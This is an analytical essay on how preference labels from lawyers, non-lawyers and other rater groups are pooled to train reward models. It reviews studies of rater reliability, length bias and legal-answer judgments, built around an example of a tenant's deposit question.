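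Pooling can also favor answers that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that strongly prefers long summaries, another that strongly prefers short ones, and a third that slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average score but narrowly win the pooled comparisons. In the tenant's case, an answer with "act quickly" but no deadline might beat both a precise answer and a practical one.

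These reversals also occur with preferences estimated from real people's choices. Using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for groups of respondents and checked whether a different mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top choice could change for 136 of those. However, survey options differ from chatbot answers, and respondents with different political leanings may not differ in the same ways as lawyers and tenants.

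### What the developer has to record

Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous labels is enough, in general, to learn the average ranking. In the example above, the divided panel of lawyers and non-lawyers favours A on average, but a panel in which every rater has a gap of −0.07, and so favours B, would produce the same 48%.

A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can notice that the panel is divided, even without knowing who the lawyers are. Suppose that each rater labels two pairs like this one. In the divided panel, a rater who chose the answer with the deadline once is probably a lawyer and will probably choose it again, so 34% of raters choose it both times, compared with 23% in the uniform panel.

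From linked labels of this kind, Shirali and colleagues estimate how much the gap varies between raters, and use the variance to correct the predicted share of comparisons that A wins:

P(A wins) ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × v

Here m is the average gap, v is the variance of the gap across raters, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and σ″ is the curve's second derivative. In the divided panel, m is 0.5 and v is 5.25. Without the correction, a gap of 0.5 implies that A wins 62% of the time. The correction lowers this to 47%, close to the true 48%. Training with the corrected formula can therefore give A the higher average score even though A loses more often than it wins. In a small simulation with three types of rater, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

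A developer could also have every type of rater label every comparison. Shirali and colleagues show that training can then converge on the right policy using only the comparisons on which all the types agree. If one lawyer and one non-lawyer label the tenant's answers, they both choose A 26.4% of the time and both choose B 1.3% of the time. The ratio of these rates is about 20, and its natural logarithm is 3, which is the sum of the two raters' gaps (4 − 1). Half of that sum is 1.5, the correct average for two equally common types. But the raters disagree in the other 72% of cases, and the method discards those labels.

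Shirali and colleagues prove a limit on training a policy directly on raters' comparisons. If there are more than three types of rater and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, any training loss of the kind they study that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. The theorem would cover a panel of lawyers, tenants, housing advisers and social workers if each group had its own scores, but not a panel of only lawyers and tenants.

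This is awkward for DPO but less so for reward models. A developer can train a separate reward model on each group's labels, average their scores and use the result to relabel the comparisons, which keeps all the data. This requires more training and storage, and each model has fewer labels to learn from. But it also lets the developer choose how much weight each group gets, which matters for mixed panels. Discipline is easy to record because raters know whether they are lawyers, whereas a developer may have to infer a difference in taste from their choices.

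Shirali and colleagues tested their agreement-based method on the language model Llama-3-8B, using artificial raters. They relabelled existing pairs of chatbot answers according to three types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For policies trained directly on the labels, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

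The gain is modest, and it took more labels. For each pair, the researchers kept drawing labels from the three simulated types until all three agreed, while the anonymous dataset needed only one label per pair. A company can't do this with real raters, because it can't keep asking a lawyer the same question until the lawyer agrees with a tenant. The ordinary reward model, trained on the pooled labels, got nearly nine comparisons in ten right despite large differences between the types. Reversals like the one in the table may therefore be fairly uncommon in practice, although length, unlike legal correctness, is an unusually easy feature to learn.

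### Reliability parameters

A different approach keeps a single set of scores and gives each rater a reliability parameter, usually written β, which multiplies the score gap d in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

A rater with β = 0 chooses at random. When the gap d is 1, a rater with β = 0.5 chooses the better answer 62% of the time, and a rater with β = 2 does so 88% of the time. The developer estimates the β values together with the scores, and labels from raters with a low β affect the scores less. Only the product of β and d affects the choices, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1.

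This works well when raters are trying to judge the same thing with different degrees of care, but not when they apply different criteria. Suppose a developer fits the model to many pairs like the tenant's, with lawyers again making up 30% of the raters. For each pair, the model has only one reward gap to explain both the lawyers' choices and the non-lawyers' opposite ones. If β can't be negative, the best fit ranks A first and gives the non-lawyers a reliability of zero, which discards 70% of the labels. With 10% lawyers, the best fit ranks B first and discards the lawyers' labels. If β can be negative, one of the groups gets a negative value, and every vote its members cast for an answer counts against that answer.

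Real lawyers and non-lawyers would agree about many pairs, so the estimates would be less extreme. Still, a model like this cannot represent a tenant who judges clarity well but law poorly. It gives that tenant a middling β, which is too low for comparisons about clarity and too high for those about deadlines.

Liu and colleagues make the same general criticism that one number per rater is restrictive, because a rater may be highly reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. They describe newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or depends on the rater's background. A model that used both prompt type and background could give each rater a different weight for each criterion, as the argument for weighting by expertise requires. Before choosing among such models, the developer has to decide what to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average score, a score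 for each subgroup, a personalised score and a robust aggregate as possible targets, and regard choosing among them as the central statistical challenge.

### Simulations with raters of different skill

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas on simulated raters, whose true reliability they can set in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) is an early example. Eight simulated trainers watched a program play Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid and marked some of its moves right or wrong. The best trainer gave correct feedback 90% of the time and the worst 20%. The program estimated each trainer's accuracy as it went along and weighted the feedback accordingly.

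The estimates converged on the true values, and the program learned faster than it did without feedback or with a fixed assumption that every trainer was 80% accurate. If a trainer is right with probability C, each piece of their feedback gets a weight of ln(C / (1 − C)). That is 2.2 for a trainer who is right 90% of the time, zero for one who guesses, and −1.4 for one who is right 20% of the time. Once the program has estimated that a trainer is usually wrong, it can do the opposite of what they recommend, so trainers with accuracies of 20% and 80% were about equally useful.

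This is clever for an adversary in Pac-Man, but it would be a disaster for a tenant who consistently prefers plain language. The program could tell the two kinds of trainer apart only because the game's score gave it an independent idea of which moves were good, and legal answers come with no such score. Yamagata and colleagues also averaged each trainer's accuracy over all situations, and they left detecting trainers who are unreliable only in some situations to future work. Their trainers marked single moves instead of comparing two options, and the program never trained a reward model.

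In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four raters with different specialities, each with a high β in one region of the task and a lower β elsewhere. They trained a reward model on the raters' comparisons in two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They either picked a rater at random for each comparison or picked the one with the most expertise on it.

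| How the experimenters chose raters and comparisons | Balancing a pole | Walking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert rater | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert rater, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert rater, mixed criterion | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The numbers are final rewards averaged over five runs, with standard deviations. Expert selection more than tripled the reward for walking. For the pole, the runs varied so much that the size of the gain is quite uncertain. The algorithm received each rater's true expertise as an input, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is not feasible with real people. The experiment therefore shows how much a developer could gain from perfect knowledge of each rater's expertise, but not how much of that gain is achievable in practice.

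The rows about pairs matter because, in this model, nobody is good at comparing an item from one speciality with an item from another. The researchers tried to avoid such comparisons by choosing pairs of similar items, and this worked more consistently when they also favoured pairs the reward model was uncertain about. The tenant's two answers require a cross-speciality comparison, since A is strong on law and B on clarity. A developer could instead show lawyers two answers that differ only in their law and show tenants two that differ only in their wording. Those labels would be more trustworthy, but they would give no direct information about how much clarity would make up for a missed deadline, which a rater has to judge in the original pair.

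Choosing raters also involves money. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) built an algorithm that decides at every step whether to act on what it knows or pay for advice, and whom to ask. Their main test was a toy recommendation system that had to work out which of three conferences published the most relevant papers for a student. It could consult three simulated professors, one of whom answered at random and another of whom was almost never wrong.

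Over 25 runs on each of 20 such problems, the algorithm earned more reward than methods that collected all their feedback at the start, and it estimated relevance more accurately. Choosing the professor mattered a lot. When the program could only ask for advice and got a random professor, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

Asking a less accurate professor was sometimes better than asking the most accurate one, because a rater who never makes mistakes reveals which item is better but not by how much. If a rater with β = 0.5 chooses one item over another 82% of the time, the gap between the items is about 3, and if the figure is 62%, the gap is about 1. A rater with β = 50 would choose the better item practically every time in both cases. Similarly, labels from lawyers who never waver about deadlines show that a deadline matters but give little information about how many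 confusing paragraphs it outweighs.

Freedman and colleagues also suggest a way to measure reliability. Every rater judges the same pair, whose correct order is already known, and β is estimated from how often each rater gets it right. If the gap between the two items is taken as one unit, a success rate of 90% corresponds to a β of 2.2 and a rate of 70% to a β of 0.85. In simulation, this method recovered the true values fairly accurately. With a mixed panel, the estimates would depend on the test pair. A pair about limitation periods would make the tenants look unreliable, and a pair about readability might do the same to the lawyers. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely and lose important perspectives, and they recommend auditing the estimates for demographic bias.

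In each of these simulations, the raters shared a standard and differed only in how accurately they applied it. The results therefore apply to specialists of varying competence, but hardly at all to lawyers and tenants who want different things from an answer. None of the simulations involved a language model. Freedman and colleagues used problems small enough for exact calculation, and say that fine-tuning language models would require approximations that they leave to future work.

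### Mixtures and reliability estimates in 2026

More recent work uses labels from real people. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for robot control, partly on comparisons by 100 crowdworkers. Their reward model contains four sub-models, called "experts" in the field, though the term has nothing to do with human expertise. For each stretch of robot movement, another component sets the weight of each sub-model's score, and the final score is the weighted average. The hope is that one sub-model will learn to reward stability, for example, and another speed.

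On six simulated locomotion tasks, robots trained with the mixture reached an average score of 84.3, compared with 77.4 for an otherwise similar reward model with a single sub-model. The mixture's extra parameters might explain some of the difference. Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of crowdworkers while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The mixture's advantage was negligible with labels from 10 people but substantial with labels from 100, mainly because the single model did worse as the pool became more varied. This is some evidence that a varied pool of real raters can harm an ordinary reward model, and that a more flexible one can avoid most of the damage.

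They also tested a method that filters out labels that look wrong. It performed well when they flipped an extra 30% of the labels at random. But with the original labels on five manipulation tasks, it did worse than a simple unfiltered model on three tasks and no better on average. Yuan and colleagues think the filter was removing comparisons that were ambiguous rather than mistaken. The two reward models differed in other ways, so this is only an interpretation. It does fit the problem with reliability parameters, which is that a procedure designed to remove errors may also remove legitimate disagreement.

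The mixture's weights depend on the robot's movement and not on who supplied the label, so two people who disagree about the same pair still share one score gap, as in pooled training. An equivalent system for legal answers might learn to score answers about eviction notices differently from those about deposit disputes, but it would not have separate scores for lawyers and tenants on answers A and B.

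Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do use raters' identities, and they train language models. Their main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 people, some ordinary annotators and some domain experts. For each rater, they estimate the probability of saying "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer. These probabilities capture habits that a single β can't, such as a tendency to avoid committing to an answer.

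Nobody knows the true answers, so the method infers the probable true answer for each comparison from the labels and the current tables, updates the tables to match, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It drops comparisons that come out as ties. The rest count for more in training if reliable raters agree about them, although even an evenly split comparison keeps some weight.

When the researchers added this method to DPO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%, and removing only the extra weight for agreement lowered it to 45.4%. With a Qwen model, however, adding the method to DPO reduced the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. On a second dataset, which doesn't identify its raters, Huang and colleagues treated each label's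 position in the record as if it identified a particular rater. Results still improved in most cases, which makes it less clear that the benefit comes from knowing who is reliable.

The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues say they aren't claiming that one answer is objectively correct, but the calculation still treats departures from the inferred answer as the rater's errors. The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple averaging. Huang and colleagues regard this as removing noise, and the benchmark results give that view some support. In a mixed panel, though, some of those apparent ties could be comparisons on which specialists and non-specialists reliably disagree, and dropping them would remove what the second group was hired to contribute. MultiPref includes both experts and ordinary annotators, so a researcher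 could use it to check whether the two groups disagree on the discarded comparisons, and whether training a separate reward model for each group works better than estimating who is right.

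## Legal answers judged by lawyers, law professors and the public

Researchers have asked members of the public, law professors and practising lawyers to judge legal answers, but in separate studies with different questions. A brief search found no study in which lawyers and non-lawyers judged the same pairs of answers, and none in which anyone trained a reward model on legal labels from both. The evidence is therefore indirect, but it gives some idea of what each group responds to and overlooks.

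### The public

Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 lay people in the UK. The researchers worked with legal professionals to write 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real posts on an online forum. ChatGPT-4o and a lawyer who specialised in the area each answered every question. Participants in the first two experiments saw all 18 questions, nine with the model's answer and nine with the lawyer's. They rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

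When 50 participants did not know who had written the answers, they gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. The researchers told another 50 participants the source of each answer, and the averages were nearly equal (7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers). When the researchers repeated the hidden-source condition with 78 new people, the model's average was again higher (7.08 against 6.82).

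These gaps are small on a nine-point scale, but they were fairly consistent from person to person. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the reported effect sizes imply that about 71% of people in the first hidden-source group, and 64% in the repeat, gave the model the higher average rating. The evidence that naming the source changes the ratings is weaker. The effect was statistically significant, but the researchers classed the support for it as "anecdotal" in their Bayesian analysis.

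In the last experiment, 110 other people tried to tell which texts came from a model. Their ratings would have put a pair with one text of each kind in the right order 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So participants who did not know the source may have had a vague idea of it, but probably no more.

People preferred the model's answers even though they were harder to read. On Lix, a readability index based on word and sentence length, the model's answers averaged 72 and the lawyers' 57, and a score of 60 already counts as very difficult. The model's answers were shorter, though, at 124 words against 170. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that language models tend to sound confident, while lawyers hedge. They did not test either explanation, but the result suggests that preference labels from non-lawyers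 may not automatically train a reward model to favour plain language.

Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, and some published examples show how much that could matter. One user wanted to put up a metal fence, but the council insisted on plain timber. The lawyer explained that, unless the property is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain national requirements, which concern height and not colour or material. The model advised the user to comply with the council, explore other options and consult a professional. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and a lay rater would have had no way of knowing that.

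Another example is much like the one about the tenant's deposit. A landlord who had allowed a dog was now threatening to evict the tenant over a "no pets" clause. The model wrote that the earlier permission might count if the tenant could prove it, and suggested legal advice or a housing charity if negotiations failed. The lawyer discussed whether a spoken agreement can change a lease and cited a Supreme Court ruling, but did not tell the tenant what to do next. The published averages cover all 18 questions, so they do not show which of these two answers people preferred.

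The experiments also differ from preference labelling in that participants rated single answers and never chose between two. Only three lawyers wrote the advice, unpaid, and one of them was a member of the research team. The researchers also cut some introductory text from the lawyers' answers, after checking with legal experts that the meaning had not changed. Still, the experiments show that lay people can have more confidence in one kind of legal answer than another for reasons that may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

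### Law professors

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) collected judgments that look much more like preference labels. They invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular textbook, and 16 took part. The professors submitted questions like those students ask after class. The researchers chose 40, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes, and policy. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the textbook.

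The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each between two anonymous answers, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, and they never judged their own answers.

The two systems won 75% of their comparisons with professors. The most successful professor won 51% of comparisons against them, and the least successful won 3%. All 16 judges chose the systems' answers more often than their colleagues', and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%. The systems' advantage was about the same on recall questions as on hypothetical and policy questions, which often have no single right answer. On average, judges flagged 12% of the professors' answers and 3.5% of the systems' answers as harmful to a student's learning, but one professor's rate was nearly 40%.

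Hiding the source was sensible. In an experiment described in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated the same documents 4.69 on average when they were labelled as human work and 4.21 when they were labelled as AI work. The label affected the students' ratings (4.81 against 4.19) more than the lawyers' (4.55 against 4.24). This bias is less of a problem in ordinary preference data, where both answers usually come from a language model.

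#### Did the professors share a standard?

When several professors judged the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from another professor, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. Gemini won 76% of the time, so the lowest agreement arithmetically possible is about 52%. Salinas and colleagues compare the professors' agreement with this minimum and conclude that the professors share a professional standard.

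The minimum is a low bar, however. Two professors who each picked Gemini's answer 76% of the time, but otherwise chose at random, would agree in 63% of cases (0.759² + 0.241²). Only agreement on policy questions is far above that. With 63% as the chance level, Cohen's kappa is about 0.37 for policy but only 0.04 for doctrine and hypotheticals. The professors clearly shared a preference for Gemini's answers, which may itself reflect a common standard. Outside policy questions, there is much less evidence that they agreed about which particular answers were better or worse than usual.

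#### Style and substance

Salinas and colleagues checked whether the professors were just responding to style. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, organisation, reading ease and confidence of tone, and used the differences between two answers to predict which one a professor would choose. Length had the strongest effect. The fitted model predicts that professors would choose an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar one about 65% of the time. They would choose an answer one standard deviation easier to read only about 43% of the time.

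The two systems won more often than these features predicted, so length and readability do not fully explain their advantage. Better content probably explains some of the rest. Some could also come from polish that the seven features did not measure, because the researchers had asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research. The result does not show that the systems know more contract law than a professor with more time to think.

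The sample also has limits. Professors at the 14 most prestigious law schools made up 22% of those invited but 38% of participants, and women were somewhat under-represented. For a mixed panel, the bigger gap is the absence of students. The professors were asked to consider clarity and usefulness to a student as well as legal accuracy, much as a developer might ask lawyers to keep the tenant in mind. It is not known whether students would have understood the chosen answers better or chosen the same ones. The professors' apparent lack of interest in reading ease is a reason to check, although reading-ease formulas, which count syllables and words per sentence, measure clarity only crudely.

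### Practising lawyers

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to legal practice, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or summarising a court order. They recruited 51 practising US lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each of 30 tasks, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 produced versions at three intended levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"). The researchers set the level by instructing the model to show more or less analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, nuance and willingness to take a position.

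On some tasks, lawyers compared the three versions in pairs. On others, they scored each version against a rubric written by legal experts, which listed criteria and the points for each. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

In the pairwise comparisons, lawyers picked the version with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put two versions in the intended order only 54.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With all the lawyers' judgments on each task pooled, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

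The difference looks so dramatic because pooling magnifies a modest advantage. Each pair of quality levels on each task received about 17 comparisons. If 17 independent raters are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores only makes them more precise, so adding lawyers won't help if the rubric measures something other than the intended qualities.

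Yang and colleagues offer two reasons why comparisons might work better. People generally find it easier to compare two things than to score either one. Lawyers may also recognise persuasive force or good strategic judgment without being able to list such qualities in advance, and a rubric directs their attention to the listed criteria. In about three quarters of cases, two versions of different intended quality received the same mark on an individual criterion. But the supplied rubrics may have been a poor match for the qualities the researchers varied, in which case better rubrics would narrow the gap.

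#### The effect of length

Length complicates the result, because the version with the higher intended quality was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. A lawyer who always chose the longer text would have scored almost perfectly. The researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker version to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent version won 43.7% of them, compared with 70.3% of the original comparisons.

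A simple model splits the original advantage into a part L that comes with length and a part Q that comes with everything else:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. About two thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length, and the excellent version would win about 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. The model assumes that reversing the lengths changed nothing else, but the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so some of L may not be bias.

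The law professors also tended to prefer longer answers, and the lawyers and students in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* clearly preferred a verbose document to a brief one. If legally trained raters favor length more than the added content justifies, they share a bias that non-lawyers might offset. The lay people in the UK experiments preferred the shorter set of answers, but those answers also differed in author and style, so this is only weak evidence that non-lawyers would offset the bias.

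Yang and colleagues defined quality largely by what lawyers care about. Their six qualities did not include whether someone without legal training could follow the text, which was reasonable for corporate legal work. Their results show that lawyers' comparisons contain a real but noisy signal about legal quality, but they cannot show whether lawyers would also notice what a tenant needs.

### Lay and legal views of contracts

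There is at least one case in which lay people and legal professionals answered the same questions, although they were judging a contract and not a chatbot's answers. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, describes a 2020 survey by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers about a consumer who was promised that a service had no fees. The fine print authorised a charge of $2.99 every time a payment was processed. Fifty-six lay people and 92 people with legal training rated how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. (Arbel's article is inconsistent about the trained group, describing it both as respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools and as clerks in Californian courts.)

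Both groups thought the fee was more enforceable than fair, and their belief that the consumer had consented fell in between. But the lay people believed more strongly that the consumer had consented and that a court would enforce the fee. They tended to treat anything in the signed contract as binding.

Suppose the tenant's lease lets the landlord keep the whole deposit after any breach. A non-lawyer might prefer an answer that tells the tenant to accept the loss, because a signed clause sounds final, while a lawyer would ask whether the clause is enforceable. But the legal professionals' view is not automatically right. Arbel points out that some courts might not regard the fee in the survey as deceptive.

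Lay people also depart from legal textbooks on negligence. In a study Arbel describes, participants rated someone who had failed to take a precaution 5 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when they learned that 90% of people took it than when they learned that 10% did. Textbooks emphasise whether the precaution was worth its cost, but this changed the ratings by only about 1 point. No lawyers took part, so the study compares the public with legal doctrine, not with the lawyers who might sit on a panel of raters.

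Arbel gave the hidden-fee scenario to eight language models and prompted them to answer as ordinary people. Five gave ratings closer to the lay group's and three closer to the professionals', a split that could easily be chance. The models' ratings were close to lay people's on enforcement, midway between the two groups' on consent, and lower than lay people's on the fairness of the fee. This is weak evidence that models answer as lay people do, so using them as a cheap substitute for non-lawyers would be risky.

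Salinas and colleagues also prompted another model, Llama-4 Maverick, to judge answers as an experienced contracts professor would. It agreed with the majority of the human professors about as often as the most typical professor did. A model used this way could apply the professors' preferences to thousands more comparisons, but it would presumably reproduce their blind spots too.

### How lay people check legal information

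Developers may not be able to rely on non-lawyers to notice when legal advice is incomplete or to look up what they don't know. In *Law at Your Fingertips*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in China who get legal information from video platforms, where lawyers and others post explanations and hold live consultations. Five had a law degree or were studying for one. Most of the other 15 said they had never noticed a problem with the quality of the information, while legally trained interviewees had concerns about it.

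Interviewees often judged presenters by how fluently and firmly they spoke, and one found those in glasses and a suit reliable. Confident writing may similarly explain some of the lay ratings in the UK experiments. To check something, interviewees with legal training searched court judgments or asked colleagues and professors. The others mostly turned to search engines, social media or more videos, and sometimes struggled to decide between conflicting answers.

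One woman had asked about child custody after a divorce. A presenter told her to get her husband to sign a written guarantee, but not what to do if he refused. He refused, and she was stuck. She discovered the gap only when she tried to follow the advice, which suggests that lay people may not be able to judge whether advice is usable just by reading it. A legal specialist among the interviewees also worried that some of the online advice would not work in practice, so legal specialists can notice usability problems too.

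These interviews suggest that letting non-lawyers search the web before labelling would not reliably make them competent judges of the law. However, the interviews were with a small group and were about videos, and they did not measure how well anyone judges written answers.

### What each group would probably notice about the tenant's answers

The clearest prediction for the two answers about the deposit is that most non-lawyers would not notice that B omits the deadline. B contains nothing false that would make them suspicious, and the interviews suggest that people rarely notice problems of quality. Law professors and practising lawyers would be much more likely to notice the omission, but they might still miss it, since professors flagged a fair number of one another's answers as harmful and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often preferred the version that was meant to be worse.

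Non-lawyers' reactions to A's dense prose are harder to predict. They might give up on it, which is the assumption behind the case for a mixed panel, or they might take its difficulty as a sign of expertise, as Schneiders and colleagues suspect their participants did. Asking a tenant to state the deadline and the next step would show whether they had understood the answer, whereas asking how confident they feel about acting on it would not, because a tenant who is merely impressed could feel just as confident.

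Lawyers might favour A for a good reason, the deadline, or for a worse one, such as a tendency to prefer longer and more complex texts. Their labels would be the same either way. Both answers may also have a flaw that neither group would notice on a quick reading. B tells the tenant to write to the landlord, but not what to do if the landlord never replies. People who have tried to recover a deposit or helped others do it, including some lawyers, housing advisers and tenants, are probably best placed to notice that.

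The studies support including specialists more strongly than they support adding non-specialists. Several findings suggest that lay people miss legal problems, but none directly shows lay raters catching a fault in an answer that lawyers had overlooked. The closest evidence is that lay people felt less confident acting on lawyers' advice than on a model's. This suggests that lawyers do not always write what the public wants to read, though writing an answer is a different skill from judging one.

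### Legal reward models and the missing comparison

Recent work on legal reward models does not fill the gap. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote rubrics, automatic scoring ranked the answers, and human annotators checked each pair. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the human agreed with the automatic ranking. That makes the test cleaner, but a similar filter applied to a panel of lawyers and non-lawyers could remove the pairs on which the two groups differ.

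The best judge in the tests was Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, which chose the right answer 87% of the time. The best reward models trained specifically for judging reached 78%, and training on legal preferences brought only limited and inconsistent gains. A model specialised in law did no better than many general ones, so a model that can answer legal questions may not be able to judge the answers.

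Giving the judges a correct reference answer raised Claude's accuracy to 92% and that of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, from 78% to 86%. These judges were programs, so the result may not carry over to people. But it fits the idea that a developer could make non-lawyers more useful by telling them the relevant rule before they compare two answers. For example, a tenant who knows there is a deadline can see that answer B leaves it out.

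*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference pairs derived from existing legal questions and answers. The researchers leave validation by legal experts to future work. So neither project tests what different human raters contribute.

Comparing the separate studies of human raters cannot show how the groups differ, because the studies used different questions, countries and instructions. The public rated their confidence in advice, the professors chose explanations for students, and the practising lawyers judged professional documents. If one group seems to value length more than another, the cause could be the raters' training, the task or the texts. More importantly for the theory, nobody can tell from these studies whether lawyers and non-lawyers make the same mistakes, because that requires both groups to judge the same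 answers.

Schneiders and colleagues have published all 18 of their questions with both answers, so it would not be hard to test directly whether non-lawyers catch problems that lawyers miss. A researcher could ask lawyers and non-lawyers to compare each pair of answers under the same instructions, have independent specialists check the law, and test whether other lay readers can work out what to do. Testing whether adding non-lawyers' labels improves a reward model would take a much larger set, because 18 pairs are far too few to train one.

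## Specialists and non-specialists judging the same answers in other fields

Outside law, several researchers have asked specialists and non-specialists to judge the same answers. The largest collection is MultiPref, which Huang and colleagues used for their reliability estimates. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs of answers, which came from six language models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines how much the labels depend on which group a developer hires. It does not report the experts' fields, so the comparison concerns expertise in general more than any particular discipline.

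### Crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref

The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs, so it is often unclear what "the experts" preferred. How often experts and crowdworkers disagree therefore depends heavily on the rule for counting splits within a group. If every split counts as a tie, the two groups name opposite winners on 2.5% of all pairs. If a split goes to answer A whenever either rater chose it, they do so on 29.8%. Jha bases the main comparison on the 2,885 pairs that need no such rule, because the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers.

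The experts and the crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, or about 265. Their labels differed on 23.6%, which also includes pairs that one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

Ordinary inconsistency could produce a figure like 9.2% even if the two groups did not differ. Suppose every rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. The two experts then both pick the better answer in 64% of pairs and both pick the worse one in 4%, and so do the two crowdworkers. Among the pairs on which each group is unanimous, the groups would pick opposite winners 11% of the time. This calculation ignores ties and assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but it shows that reversals alone are weak evidence of a difference in judgment. Jha calls 9.2% a floor, since unanimous pairs are probably the easier ones. It may be a floor for how often the labels conflict, but not for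 how much the groups differ.

Jha's second dataset supports this reading. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged the same answers. Each group was unanimous on 246 comparisons, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of these. That is nearly the MultiPref figure, although neither group consisted of crowdworkers. A clearer test would compare how often an expert and a crowdworker disagree with how often two experts or two crowdworkers do, but Jha gives only the figure for two experts.

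#### Why the ranking stayed the same

The experts' and crowdworkers' labels put the six models in the same order. Each model gains from some reversed pairs and loses from others, so most of the effect cancels. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, chance reversals would account for roughly 1 point of that. The groups' preferences therefore probably differ, but not by much.

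A longer ranking would be less stable because its models would have closer win rates. The closest two of the six had win rates 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. If models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, changing the raters would have a 28% chance of altering the order at all with six models, 86% with ten and more than 99.9% with twenty.

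Jha suspects that these disagreements affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual labels, but did not train one. The risk may be smaller than this suggests, since reversals in random directions partly cancel during training too. A consistent difference would do more damage, for example if crowdworkers kept choosing answers that omit a caveat. Jha checked for one pattern, whether disagreement depended on the quality gap between the two models, and found that the groups differed about as often when the gap was large as when it was small.

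### Whose judgment AI judges resemble

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so it matters whether the models' judgments are closer to those of specialists or the crowd. Jha had three open models each judge 2,500 MultiPref pairs, with the answers shown in both orders. On pairs where a model chose the same answer both times, its choice matched the crowd's majority label more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three models.

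The models' lean towards the crowd is small compared with their inconsistency. Swapping the order of the answers reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. When only the output format changed, one model matched its earlier labels just 47% of the time. When Jha counted all the pairs instead of only the consistent ones, the lean fell to between 2 and 4 points, and for two of the models it was no longer clearly different from zero. Jha speculates that the models learned this lean from crowdworkers' preference data, but could not test this. The models' lean towards lay people in Arbel's contract scenario was also weak.

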